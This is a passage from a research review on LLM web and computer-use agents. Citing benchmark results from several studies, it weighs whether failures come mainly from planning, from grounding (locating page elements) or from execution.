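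This version divides the page into four sections, and for each one the model either proposes an action or indicates that none is needed. A grounding stage then matches each proposal to an element, and the agent chooses one of the remaining proposals. The original SeeAct took the first, while the modified version uses a language model to compare them, with GPT-4o performing best.

| Stage | Steps still correct with GPT-4o |
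|---|---|
| Describes the recorded action | 70.2% |
| Matches it to the right element and operation | 62.9% |
| Keeps it as the final choice, taking the first proposal | 48.8% |
| Keeps it as the final choice, with a language model comparing proposals | 54.3% |

Grounding lost about 7 points, picking the right element for 90% of the correct descriptions. Shlomov and colleagues found almost exactly the same rate, even though here the model wrote its own descriptions. The agreement is partly luck, because the scores for individual stages are approximate. Röder and colleagues used a classifier to decide which element a description referred to, and it was right only 86% of the time.

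Deciding what to do caused many more failures. Nearly 30% of steps failed because GPT-4o didn't describe the recorded action, even though the researchers scored this stage only on the section that contained the right element. Choosing between proposals lowered the score by another 9 to 14 points. Across the six models, the final choice was right 73% of the time with two proposals and 56% with four. These scores are lower than those in the IBM test, probably because the model had already judged every option to be a good next action.

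Giving the models a list of elements at the start had mixed effects. With GPT-4o, the share of steps still correct after grounding rose from 62.9% to 69.6%, but the final score fell from 54.3% to 51.0%. A model given a list tends to pick something even in a section where it should do nothing, so the final stage has more wrong proposals to reject.

The researchers also sorted the errors of another model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, by hand. The percentages imply a sample of about 79 errors.

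| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| Reasonable action that the recorded person didn't take | 39.2% |
| Different use or order of filters | 11.4% |
| Mistake in reasoning | 21.5% |
| Confusion between similar elements | 20.3% |
| Mistake in the dataset | 7.6% |

About half of the supposed errors were therefore acceptable actions. For a task about buying Nike shoes, for instance, the model opened the Nike brand page, while the recorded person had opened the "Shoes" category. Nobody tested whether these actions led to the goal, so some may have been dead ends. A stricter check, which accepted only actions that appeared elsewhere in the same recording, improved scores by up to 8.3%. That check can accept filters applied in a different order, but not a route that the recorded person never used.

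The genuine mistakes were split almost evenly between poor reasoning and confusion between similar elements. This matters for the IBM result because Shlomov and colleagues had removed nearly all the duplicates from their sample before comparing planning with grounding. This removed one of the most common causes of grounding errors but kept the many steps on which a good plan could count as wrong.

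Correcting for both choices brings the planning and grounding scores much closer together than the original 49% and 90%. If half of the failures in the IBM planning test were acceptable actions, planning accuracy would be about 75%. Grounding accuracy, with duplicates included, would be between 70% and 90%. These estimates are rough, since they apply one model's errors to another, but planning still looks like the larger problem.

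### Testing planning without any clicks

Another way around the problem is to ask planning questions that have only one right answer. Jandial, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fine-Grained Planning Abilities of VLM Web Agents*, gave four such tests to nineteen open models that read both images and text, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The models didn't have to find or click anything.

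| Question | People | Guessing | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two screenshots comes earlier in a task? | 96.2% | 50% | Best 65.9%, almost all others no better than guessing |
| Do two sequences of actions leave a form in the same state? | 97% | 50% | Most near or below guessing |
| Which of four plans completes a task on a real website? | 90% | 25% | Only three above 50% |
| Which plan completes a form that already contains mistakes? | 99.2% | 20–25% | Most below 50% |

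In the third test, the wrong plans contained the right steps in the wrong order, such as buying a product before searching for it. Every model did better when the wrong plans contained a step from an unrelated task, such as searching for flights while buying shampoo. The models could often tell that a step didn't belong, but they were much worse at judging which steps had to come first.

These results are better evidence of weak planning than a low Mind2Web score, because the researchers checked that each question had one correct answer. But the tests don't measure planning alone. When asked which screenshot came earlier, models tended strongly to choose the one labelled "Picture 1". Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions was about 47 percentage points higher when that was the right answer. A model with this bias will score close to 50% even if it can tell that a search page comes before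 its results. Some mistakes on the form test were also errors of perception. In one, the model misread a number as being in the first text box when it was in another.

The nineteen models were also far from the best available in 2025. Jandial and colleagues couldn't afford to run the full tests on large commercial models. In a smaller check, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, chose the right plan from the reordered ones about half the time. Size had no consistent effect. Larger Qwen2-VL models did better than smaller ones, but the largest LLaVA-1.6 model was hardly better than the smaller ones in its family. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, and it lowered the score of the best model on the form test by 12%.

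The researchers compared planning scores with success on Mind2Web-Live for three of the models. LLaVA-1.6 averaged 41.7% on the planning tests and completed 4.8% of the live tasks. Phi-3.5 averaged 44.8% and completed 13.3%, while Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 60.3% and completed 19.3%. The models rank in the same order on both measures, which is consistent with planning limiting web agents. But three models are too few to show this, and a model better at reading screens would probably do better on both.

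## Can an agent carry out a plan written by a human?

Jandial and colleagues tested planning without any clicking. Aghzal and colleagues, in a study presented at the language-processing conference ACL in July 2026, instead gave agents plans that people had checked and measured how often the agents could carry them out. The best of their three models, OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano, completed 38.5% of the plans and 36.4% of the tasks. Based on this result, they consider execution the main bottleneck.

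### What the human plans contained

The researchers started with the key nodes that experts had marked for Mind2Web-Live's 104 test tasks. gpt-5-nano turned these nodes into short written steps, and the researchers corrected any that were incomplete, badly phrased or too specific. The "human" plan is therefore a list of checkpoints chosen by people but worded mostly by a model. For finding deals at the Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park, the two steps are to go to the park's page and then open its ticket store.

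The agent works on one subgoal at a time. It reads a text version of the page and chooses an action, such as clicking, filling in a form, searching Google or going straight to a web address. A checker, which is also gpt-5-nano, then reads the page and the history and decides whether the agent has achieved the subgoal. If so, the agent moves on to the next subgoal. If the agent keeps failing, it can write a new plan.

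The plans had three subgoals on average, and the agent took about seven actions per plan. Failures compound over subgoals as they do over single steps. If each subgoal had an independent 73% chance of success, the agent would complete about 38.5% of plans. The model could therefore have carried out most subgoals and still failed most plans.

With human plans, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% of the tasks and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 17.3%. So even with the plan fixed, the choice of model could raise the success rate by about 70%. However, gpt-5-nano judged all three models, including itself.

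### How much better were they than the model's own plans?

A low score with a good plan doesn't show that planning is unimportant, because a bad plan might have done far worse. Aghzal and colleagues therefore had the models write their own plans, both in ordinary prose and in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal language for planning software. PDDL describes each action by what must be true before it and what becomes true afterwards. In the truck task from earlier, sorting the search results might look like this:

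```
(:action sort_results
  :parameters (?order)
  :precondition (results-visible)
  :effect (sorted-by ?order))
```

The agent can sort the results only when they are visible, and sorting puts them in the order it requested. The plan is a short list of actions, such as `(search_trucks)`, `(sort_results "lowest rate")` and `(select_top_result)`.

The table compares gpt-5-nano's plans with the human ones.

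| | Human plan | Prose plan | PDDL plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals per task | 3.04 | 5.51 | 4.39 |
| Browser actions per task | 7.08 | 11.94 | 8.89 |
| Human steps matched by one step | – | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps split into several | – | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps matched only in part | – | 5.7% | 7.4% |
| Human steps missing | – | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | – | 29.4% | 15.4% |

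The model rarely left out a step from the human plan, and was much more likely to add steps or split one into several. For the task of finding a men's winter coat in size large on clearance, the prose plan had eight steps. One was to apply a winter-clothing filter if the site had one. The last was to allow other sizes if nothing matched, which would have ignored the requested size.

Agents did better with human plans than with prose plans, but only slightly better than with PDDL plans. The small gap between human and PDDL plans is better evidence for the team's conclusion than the 36.4% success rate, because it means a human plan added little to what the model could write itself.

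Some of PDDL's advantage over prose, however, may come from easier checking rather than better planning. The model wrote the plan first and then defined the actions to be consistent with it, so the preconditions couldn't expose a bad plan. But the checker also received these definitions, which specified what each subgoal should achieve.

### Does a plan help at all?

Those comparisons are between one plan and another. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that agents could complete only with a plan. They first ran an agent with no separate planning stage on 381 WebArena tasks, five times with each of five models. It failed 158 of the tasks on all 25 attempts.

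For those 158 tasks, the team added a planner, a model that wrote a single plan at the start from the goal and a screenshot of the first page. A second model, the executor, then followed the plan. The planner used one of four formats: numbered subgoals, a narrative, a checklist of requirements, or pseudocode (an informal version of a computer program). The team used the same three models for both roles and tested every combination.

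Agents with plans completed 45 of the 158 tasks (28%) at least once across all setups, but the best single setup completed only 10.7% at least once in five runs. In that setup, GPT-4.1-mini wrote numbered subgoals and Gemini 2.5 Flash carried them out. It succeeded on 47% of its runs at the tasks it solved at least once, which is about 5% of all its runs.

The total of 45 also overstates the benefit of planning, because across all the setups, each task got 195 attempts with a plan and only 25 without. If an agent had a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt, with or without a plan, it would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts and a 98% chance in 195.

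Luck can't explain all of these successes, however, and planning probably did make a few tasks achievable. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote narrative plans and followed them itself, it solved about eight of the tasks, succeeding on 75% of its runs at those eight. At that success rate, it would almost never have failed all five of its earlier runs at any of them. The executor also ran with less randomness than the earlier agent, which may have made successful routes easier to repeat.

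The format of the plan mattered little on average. Across the nine pairs of models, the share of tasks solved at least once ranged from 5.1% for pseudocode to 6.3% for narratives. But individual models seemed to do better with particular formats. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, for example, followed checklists best. Averaged over all four formats, Zambrano and colleagues' results varied more with the choice of executor than with the choice of planner.

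| Model | Tasks solved when it was the planner | Tasks solved when it was the executor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.5% | 7.9% |

Changing the executor moved the average by more than three percentage points, compared with one point for changing the planner. That fits the view that execution is the bottleneck, although three points is only about five tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best executor here but the worst in the study by Aghzal and colleagues. The two studies compared it with different models and used different scaffolds, so a model's skill at execution may depend a lot on the software around it.

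### When the plan comes before the page

A plan written at the start can also mislead an agent, because the model has to guess what later pages will look like. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) compared two GPT-4o-mini agents on WebArena. One chose each action based on the current page. The other wrote a complete plan first and kept it in view at every step.

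One task was to find how long it would take to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The model's plan didn't include switching the map to walking directions, probably because it relied on the site showing all travel times together. A person doing the task saw that the map was set to another mode of travel and changed it.

The researchers completed 794 of the 812 WebArena tasks themselves and recorded their steps to compare with the agents'. The step-by-step agent reproduced 82% of the human steps, and the agent with a full plan reproduced 58%. The full-plan agent also took more actions, about 20 per task compared with 15, while people needed only 8. A different route isn't necessarily wrong, but the extra actions suggest that many of the planned steps were unnecessary.

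The full-plan agent scored higher on element accuracy, with 89.9% against 82.5%. Unlike Mind2Web's measure of the same name, this one compares the action the agent announced with the action the browser performed. An agent that announces a click on the wrong button and then clicks it is scored as correct.

Some of the mismatches were formatting errors. In one, the model wrote `scroll [direction=down]`, but the scaffold accepted only `scroll [down]`, so nothing happened. The higher score therefore isn't evidence that planning ahead helps an agent find the right element.

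The success rates don't show which agent is better either. Shahnovsky and Dror report overall rates of 38.4% for the step-by-step agent and 36.3% for the other, but neither agent exceeded 13% on any of the five websites, and an average can't be higher than every number that goes into it. The overall figures are close to the sums of the five rates, so they may have added the rates instead of averaging them.

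### What one round of replanning added

If plans fail because the model hasn't seen the site, a second plan should be better than the first. Aghzal and colleagues tested this by letting an agent that had failed write one new plan, which could continue from the last subgoal the agent had achieved or start again. With gpt-5-nano, subgoal completion and task success rose substantially, whether the plans were in prose or PDDL, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little.

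The new plans worked better but were less like the human ones. In PDDL, the share of human steps with a single match fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and the share missing rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. Part of this change may come from the method of comparison. An agent that continued from its last success only had to list the remaining steps, so steps it had already completed could look like omissions.

The improvement may come from what the agent learned about the site during its first attempt, or simply from having another try. Giving some agents a second attempt at their original plan would distinguish between these explanations.

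If the agent did learn something, the result is evidence against the team's main conclusion. The same executor succeeded more often with a different plan, so some of the failures blamed on execution must have come from plans that didn't fit the site. For example, a subgoal to use a filter that the site doesn't have would look like an execution failure, even though no executor could achieve it.

Zambrano and colleagues also tested agents that rewrote their plan at every step. These agents succeeded slightly more often than agents following one fixed list of subgoals when the model was Qwen (2.8% of runs against 2.1%) or Gemini (3.7% against 3.0%), and equally often when it was GPT-4.1-mini. The differences are too small to favor either approach. Rewriting also caused problems, as the agents sometimes went in circles or marked parts of the task as complete too early.

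The benefit of replanning may be larger on longer tasks. The agent in *WebDART* (2026) revises its plan as new pages reveal useful filters or shortcuts. It beat earlier agents by up to 13.7 percentage points on WebChoreArena, a test of complex chores, but only matched them on the easier WebArena. It also splits each task into navigation, information extraction and execution, so replanning may not explain the whole gain.

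### What went wrong during execution

One of gpt-5-nano's runs on the Great Escape task shows how varied execution failures can be. The agent had to select the park on the Six Flags website. It began with a Google search and clicked a result about deals at Great Adventure, a different park. It then opened a list of Six Flags sites and tried to select the Great Escape from a menu, but the command failed. It opened the menu and tried the same command twice more, but it failed both times.

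The first mistake was a bad choice of link. The later failures are harder to classify, because the agent had found the right menu and named the right park. The menu may have been a custom design that the scaffold's selection command couldn't operate. A person would probably have clicked the park's name in the open menu instead, but the agent kept repeating a command that didn't work.

Aghzal and colleagues counted several kinds of trouble in gpt-5-nano's runs.

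| Problem | Rate | Measured as a share of |
|---|---|---|
| The action changed nothing on the page | 34.2% | all actions |
| The web address didn't exist | 32.0% | attempts to go straight to an address |
| The action took place outside the required website | 16.7% | all actions |
| The agent repeated one action more than three times | 10.4% | failures |

Some of the actions that changed nothing were probably harmless. For example, the agent could save information for later, which doesn't affect the page. The nonexistent addresses are a clearer sign of trouble, because they suggest the model was guessing how the site was organized.

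The agent also misread subgoals. When it had to filter for the safety department, it clicked a button labeled "Safety" that led to a page about the company's safety practices. In another case, it entered a ZIP code and, without looking at the result, assumed that the search had worked.

Invented page elements had little effect on the main results. In the human-plan runs, where the agent could search the web and go straight to an address, only 3% of actions were invalid, compared with 34% when the model had to write out each target in full. Most errors with the human plans therefore involved real elements and valid commands.

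### Why models invent page elements

When a model names a button that isn't on the page, the cause may be a bad choice of strategy, even though the mistake looks like a grounding error. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on live websites from Online-Mind2Web. The model received a list of the actions available on each page, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list.

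Most often, the model tried to use an element with a name like "Search", "Explore" or "Find" that wasn't on the page. On the car dealer CarMax's website, it tried to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 by typing into a search box that didn't exist, when it could have clicked the "Shop" link and browsed the cars. The model apparently chose to search before checking that the page allowed it.

To look for signs of this decision, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one invented action and one valid action, the classifier rated the invented one as more likely to be invented 80% of the time. This is consistent with the model committing to a strategy early, but the classifier may also have picked up on features of pages where the model tends to fail.

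Intervening in the model gave more direct evidence. Just as the model began to write the target, the researchers shifted its internal activity away from the pattern associated with invented elements. This corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into invented ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, the share of invented ones would fall from about 33% to 10%. The other actions would refer to something on the page but wouldn't necessarily help with the task.

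The correction became much less effective when the researchers changed the action list from JSON to a numbered list, so the pattern they had found depended partly on how the scaffold presented the page. Changing individual parts of the network did little, and even the best combination corrected only 8.9% of invented actions.

The researchers added noise to the model's internal representation of different parts of the prompt in cases where it would otherwise write "Search". The probability of "Search" was 0.67 with noise on the task description and 0.33 with noise on the action list, so the model wasn't simply ignoring the page. Something in the list seems to encourage it to invent a search box, though the researchers couldn't identify what.

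### How much of execution is choosing what to do?

A stronger agent might carry out human plans better than this experiment suggests. The models were small and cheap, and they read only text, so they couldn't use the layout or images to tell similar elements apart. The scoring was also imprecise. When Aghzal and colleagues reviewed 50 final judgments by hand, they agreed with 43. If 14% of all judgments were wrong, the true success rate could be anywhere from 22% to 50%, so the agent would still have failed at least half of the tasks.

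Errors in checking subgoals are more serious because they affect what the agent does next. The researchers agreed with 41 of the 50 checks they reviewed, or 82%. A plan with three subgoals needs at least three checks, and at that rate all three would be right only 55% of the time. If the checker wrongly rejects a subgoal, the agent returns to work it has already finished, and if it wrongly approves one, the agent moves on too early. The checker may therefore cause some of the failures that appear to be failures of execution.

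The definition of execution matters even more. The human plan specified only the subgoals, so the agent had to choose the actions for each one, more than two on average. Some of these choices, such as searching Google for Six Flags deals, are of the kind that Shlomov and colleagues count as planning.

SeeAct failed nearly half of its live tasks even when humans did the grounding, and gpt-5-nano failed nearly two-thirds of its tasks with subgoals written by humans. In both experiments the model still chose every action, so wrong choices could explain many of the failures.

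A rough calculation suggests that errors in locating elements can't explain all of the failures. At the 90% to 97% accuracy of the IBM grounding test, an agent would complete all seven actions of an average human plan without a location error 49% to 81% of the time. gpt-5-nano completed only 38.5% of the plans, even though it could recover from some mistakes. The IBM test left out most look-alike elements, so grounding would be less accurate in real use, which may explain some of the gap.

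*WARC-Bench* (2025) tests execution with almost no high-level planning. Its 438 tasks are each about as long as a single subgoal, such as typing "MacBook Pro" into a particular cell of a spreadsheet or choosing a start date from a calendar. The agent works on archived copies of real webpages that still respond to its actions, and a program, not a language model, judges the result. The best model completed 64.8% of the tasks.

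If a longer task needed three subtasks of that difficulty, an agent with this success rate would finish it only 27% of the time, even with a perfect list of subgoals. Most tasks are probably easier, because the benchmark concentrates on parts of a page that take several interactions to operate. Training on such tasks helped open models, which reached 48.8% after training on examples and 52.8% after further training that rewarded them for completing tasks.

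But even these short tasks require an agent both to choose an action and to locate the right element on the page. To pick a date two months away, an agent has to notice which month the calendar shows, decide to move forward, find the small arrow and click it twice. If it ends up on the wrong date, the program records the same failure whether the agent missed the arrow or clicked it one time too many.

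## What changes when only the planner or only the grounder is improved?

One way to separate bad choices from missed clicks is to replace only the planner or only the grounder and see how much the success rate changes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *MMBench-GUI* with agents that saw only screenshots. A better grounder multiplied the success rate by 2.8, while a better planner multiplied it by only 1.15. They concluded that grounding was the main bottleneck.

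### Replacing one part at a time

The main comparison used 719 tasks on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android and the web, each involving a single application. The 155 web tasks came from WebArena. The agents had no DOM or accessibility tree, so they had to give the coordinates of every click.

To test grounding, the team first had GPT-4o do everything, then had UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate screens, locate elements instead. To test planning, they first had UI-TARS-1.5-7B do everything, then had GPT-4o do the planning. Both tests therefore ended with GPT-4o planning and UI-TARS-1.5-7B locating elements. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with limits of 15 and 50 steps.

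| Agent | All tasks, 15 steps | All tasks, 50 steps | Web tasks, 15 steps | Web tasks, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 7.1 | 9.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 20.2 | 23.0 | 12.3 | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o with UI-TARS-1.5-7B as grounder | 20.9 | 26.6 | 22.6 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o with UGround as grounder | 19.4 | 25.1 | 23.2 | 26.5 |

On the web, GPT-4o alone completed 3 of the 155 tasks within 15 steps. With UGround, the grounder from SeeAct's developers, it completed 36. Alone, GPT-4o could rarely carry out even a good plan because it could hardly locate anything on a screenshot. In a separate test with 3,574 instructions, it hit the target 2.9% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4.7%, compared with about 65% for each of the two specialized grounders.

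The factor of 2.8 therefore measures the benefit of giving GPT-4o an ability it almost completely lacked. It is much weaker evidence of what improved grounding would do for agents that can already click where they intend to.

The factor of 1.15 is also hard to generalize because it comes from comparing only two planners. One was a small native agent, a single model trained both to choose actions and to locate their targets. The other was GPT-4o, which was already more than a year old. Nobody measured how much better GPT-4o was at planning, so the improvement in planning may have been much smaller than the increase in grounding accuracy from 3% to 64%.

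The average also combines very different results across platforms. With 50 steps, using GPT-4o as the planner raised success on web tasks from 14.2% to 25.8%, a factor of 1.8. On Linux, which accounted for more than a third of the tasks, it lowered success from 29.8% to 22.9%. Without Linux, the factor for the better planner would be about 1.5. The drop on Linux may have occurred because UI-TARS was trained on tasks more like the Linux ones, or because some information was lost when GPT-4o had to describe each action in words. Replacing the planner also changed the agent's prompts and available actions, so the comparison didn't completely isolate the effect of planning.

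### When two weaknesses multiply

Simple arithmetic explains why a better grounder can make such a large difference in one study and so little in another. Suppose that at each step an agent chooses the right action with probability $p$ and then finds its target with probability $g$. The earlier formula for finishing $n$ steps without a mistake then becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = (pg)^n$$

The table shows the result for a seven-step task.

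| Right choice ($p$) | Right target ($g$) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 23% |
| 90% | 100% | 48% |
| 100% | 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Planning and grounding are equally good at the start, but whichever is perfected second appears to matter more. Perfecting grounding first raises success by 25 percentage points, and perfecting planning then adds another 52. In the opposite order, planning adds 25 points and grounding adds 52.

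Comparing ratios avoids this problem, since each improvement multiplies success by 2.1 in either order. But the ratio still depends on how weak the part was initially. Over seven steps, raising $g$ from 50% to 90% multiplies success by 61, while raising it from 90% to 95% multiplies it by less than 1.5. The factors of 2.8 and 1.15 therefore describe the models that Wang and colleagues swapped, and other models could give very different factors.

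If $g$ is close to zero, no planner can help. With GPT-4o's 3% accuracy on screenshots, a seven-step task would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success even with perfect planning.

A better grounder also helps little when the planner is very weak. *CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o alone completed one of about 127 tasks in desktop software for algebra, biochemistry, mapping and astronomy, and that adding UGround raised this to two. The same combination had increased success twelvefold on web tasks. GPT-4o probably didn't know how to use the scientific software, so locating its buttons more accurately made little difference.

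### Why real agents do better than the formula

The formula underestimates how often real agents succeed. On web screenshots, UGround located about 77% of targets, averaged over instructions describing an element's appearance and those describing its function. People need about eight actions for a typical WebArena task. If every action required a click, a perfect planner with UGround would complete only 12% of such tasks, but GPT-4o and UGround together completed 23% to 26%.

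Retries are one likely reason. If an agent with 90% grounding accuracy notices every missed click and can try once more with the same chance of success, its effective accuracy rises to 99%. In the seven-step example, this raises success from 23% to 45%, almost as much as perfect grounding would. An agent can also take another route, use the keyboard, or open a page by its web address.

The results for different step limits fit this explanation, since an agent that almost never hits its target gains little from more attempts. Raising the limit from 15 to 50 steps added 5.7 percentage points for GPT-4o with either grounder, but only 2.2 for GPT-4o alone. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, a 2025 paper on the JEDI grounders, reports a similar pattern on OSWorld. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of tasks alone and 22.7% with the JEDI-7B grounder and a limit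 of 15 steps. Raising the limit to 100 steps increased that to only 27.0%.

More attempts also don't help if the agent keeps making the same mistake. Sun and colleagues ran their agents eight times on each task. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that they later used as a planner, succeeded on 7.6% of its runs. If every task had the same 7.6% chance of success, the model would have completed about 47% of the tasks at least once in eight runs. It completed only 19.5%, so it must have failed many of the same tasks almost every time.

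The way Zambrano and colleagues break down success rates makes this easier to see:

$$\text{success rate} = \text{tasks solved at least once} \times \text{success rate on those tasks}$$

Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 19.5% of the tasks at least once, and it succeeded on 39% of its runs on those tasks. Better grounding could make these successes more consistent, but the tasks it failed every time may require knowledge or planning that it doesn't have.

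A higher success rate doesn't always mean an agent is better at recovering from mistakes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) found that failure was closely associated with staying off the correct path and repeating actions without making progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks, about 64%, but had the lowest recovery score. It may have succeeded by making fewer mistakes, and the few it made may have been harder to fix.

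### Tasks that require several applications

Wang and colleagues also tested agents on 248 tasks that required more than one application or browser tab. One task was to find the time and place of the CVPR 2023 conference online, then create a calendar event for the same day and month in 2090. With a limit of 50 steps, GPT-4o alone completed 3.7% of the tasks and GPT-4o with UGround completed 4.3%, a difference of one or two tasks.

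An agent could choose sensible actions on each screen and click accurately but still fail this task if it forgot the date before opening the calendar. The researchers blamed limited memory and missing actions more than planning or perception. For example, several native agents had no command for switching browser tabs, so the researchers didn't test them on the web tasks.

The evidence for the role of memory comes from where agents failed, not from a test that gave an agent a better memory. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the grounder, GPT-4o succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, about twice its rate with UGround. The two grounders locate elements with almost the same accuracy, so something else probably caused the difference, which is only about 11 tasks.

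Remembering the date would count as planning under Shlomov and colleagues' broad definition. The formula includes it only if $p$ covers memory as well as choosing the next action.

### Does this apply to agents that read the DOM?

An agent that chooses from a list of page elements doesn't have to give coordinates, so its grounding is much more accurate to begin with. *Prune4Web* (Zhang et al.) gave models a correct description of the next small step and asked them to find the element in the page's HTML. GPT-4o was right 71% of the time when it made its own shortlist. When a program made the shortlist using keywords that GPT-4o had chosen, accuracy rose to 81%. Guaranteeing that the shortlist included the right element raised accuracy only to 83%.

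These figures and GPT-4o's 2.9% on screenshots come from different tests, but the gap between them is too large for the choice of examples to explain. The twelvefold gain from adding UGround therefore shouldn't carry over to agents that read the DOM.

Prune4Web's grounding gains were also much smaller on live websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed as the team added each part.

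| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Grounder only | 36.8 | 21.1 |
| Planner and grounder | 42.1 | 26.3 |
| Planner, keyword filter and grounder | 42.1 | 31.6 |

The paper mentions 30 tasks, but the percentages fit a total of 19, which would make each increase in the table a single extra task. Differences that small can't show whether planning or grounding matters more. The results are consistent with the keyword filter helping a weaker model more than a stronger one, but don't prove it.

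The team's training results are more informative about the value of filtering. On the saved pages, a fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters was exactly as accurate with the filtered list as a model six times larger. Once the filter had removed most of the page, matching the description to an element evidently took little reasoning.

### What happens when grounding already works?

Developers soon combined trained grounders with stronger planners, as *GTA1* (2025) did with o3 and GPT-5. When the planner is strong and several grounders are capable, benchmark scores are no longer a reliable way to choose between the grounders. In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write every instruction and changed only the model that carried it out. The table gives each grounder's accuracy on two tests and the agent's success on OSWorld, in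 percent.

| Grounder | ScreenSpot-Pro | CUActSpot | OSWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 71.1 | 15.4 | 37.7 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 65.8 | 15.3 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.5 | 63.6 | 44.1 |
| Phi-Ground-Any-4B | 26.3 | 44.4 | 42.4 |

The two grounders with the best ScreenSpot-Pro scores produced the two weakest agents. ScreenSpot-Pro tests only single clicks, while the team's own test, CUActSpot, also includes dragging and drawing, and covers text, tables and images. CUActSpot scores match the OSWorld results better. This suggests that grounding still mattered, but that ScreenSpot-Pro measured the wrong part of grounding. Four grounders are too few to be sure, and GPT-5.4 may have been best at following instructions it had written itself.

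The largest difference on OSWorld was 6.4 percentage points, or about 24 tasks. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a working grounder, its success rate rose by 17 points. Better grounding seems to help less when an agent can already find most of its targets.

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that several agents can share, includes a similar comparison on 51 tasks. A planner divides each task into subtasks for up to five workers to carry out. The workers choose their own actions and locate the elements, so they do everything that Aghzal and colleagues would call execution.

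| Planner | Worker | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Seed-1.8 | 9 |
| Seed-1.8 | Seed-1.8 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Seed-1.8 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | Seed-1.8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 | 18 |
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 |

Adding a planner helped a great deal, but the choice of planning model hardly mattered. Seed-1.8 completed more than twice as many tasks when a second copy of it did the planning. Running workers in parallel doesn't explain the gain, because GPT-5.4 with a single Seed-1.8 worker completed 21 tasks.

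The same GPT-5.4 planner multiplied Seed-1.8's success by 2.2 but Claude's by only 1.3. If planning and execution were independent, as in the formula, the two factors should be about equal. Claude may already have been doing some of the work the planner did for Seed-1.8. But with only 51 tasks, the difference could be partly due to chance.

Dividing the work can also make an agent worse. Adding GPT-5.4 as a planner raised Seed-1.8's overall success rate on OSWorld from 51.5% to 59.1%, but its success rate on the Chrome browser tasks fell from 63.0% to 45.7%. The planner received only written summaries of what the worker had done, and each new worker session received only text from the planner. The researchers think these text-only exchanges lost visual details that browser tasks depend on. In one Chrome task, the worker received more than 4,000 characters of history and still failed.

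### Training a planner for a fixed executor

Training only the planner is a more direct test than replacing it with a different model. Sun and colleagues paired Qwen2.5-VL-32B as planner with UI-TARS-1.5-7B as executor, and trained only the planner because they had found that the executor followed clear plans well but the planner often struggled to produce them.

At each step in training, the planner writes several possible next moves, and the executor turns each one into an action. The planner receives a reward based on whether the action is of the right type and how close it comes to the correct position or value. To decide which plans to encourage, the method compares each reward with the others in the group:

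$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

Plans with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The executor doesn't change. The correct actions come from earlier runs that a panel of open models has judged successful, so people don't have to label them.

The team first trained a specialist planner for each of the four scientific programs, then used about 770 successful runs by these specialists to train one general planner. The table gives averages over eight runs on each task.

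| Agent | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 5.1% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B alone | 7.6% | 19.5% |
| Specialist planners with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 32.1% |
| General planner with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The final agent could solve twice as many tasks as Qwen2.5-VL-32B alone, and it succeeded more consistently on the tasks it could solve (53% of runs, up from 39%). The table has no result for the same two models paired without training, so training may not have caused all of this improvement. Some of the first increase, from 7.6% to 14.4%, may have come from adding a better grounder. The second increase, to 21.0%, is clearer evidence that a better planner helps, since the executor stayed the same.

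But even that gain may not come entirely from better decisions. The reward depends on what the executor does with a plan, so the planner can also improve by learning which wording works with this executor. Testing the trained planner with a different executor would help separate the two effects. If most of the gain disappeared, the planner would mainly have learned to word its plans for UI-TARS.

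### Training both parts together

In *Co-EPG*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made this communication an explicit goal of training. They used two copies of the same small open model, one as planner and the other as grounder, and trained them on Mind2Web in three rounds. The planner describes the next action, and several grounders try to find its target from that description. Its reward is

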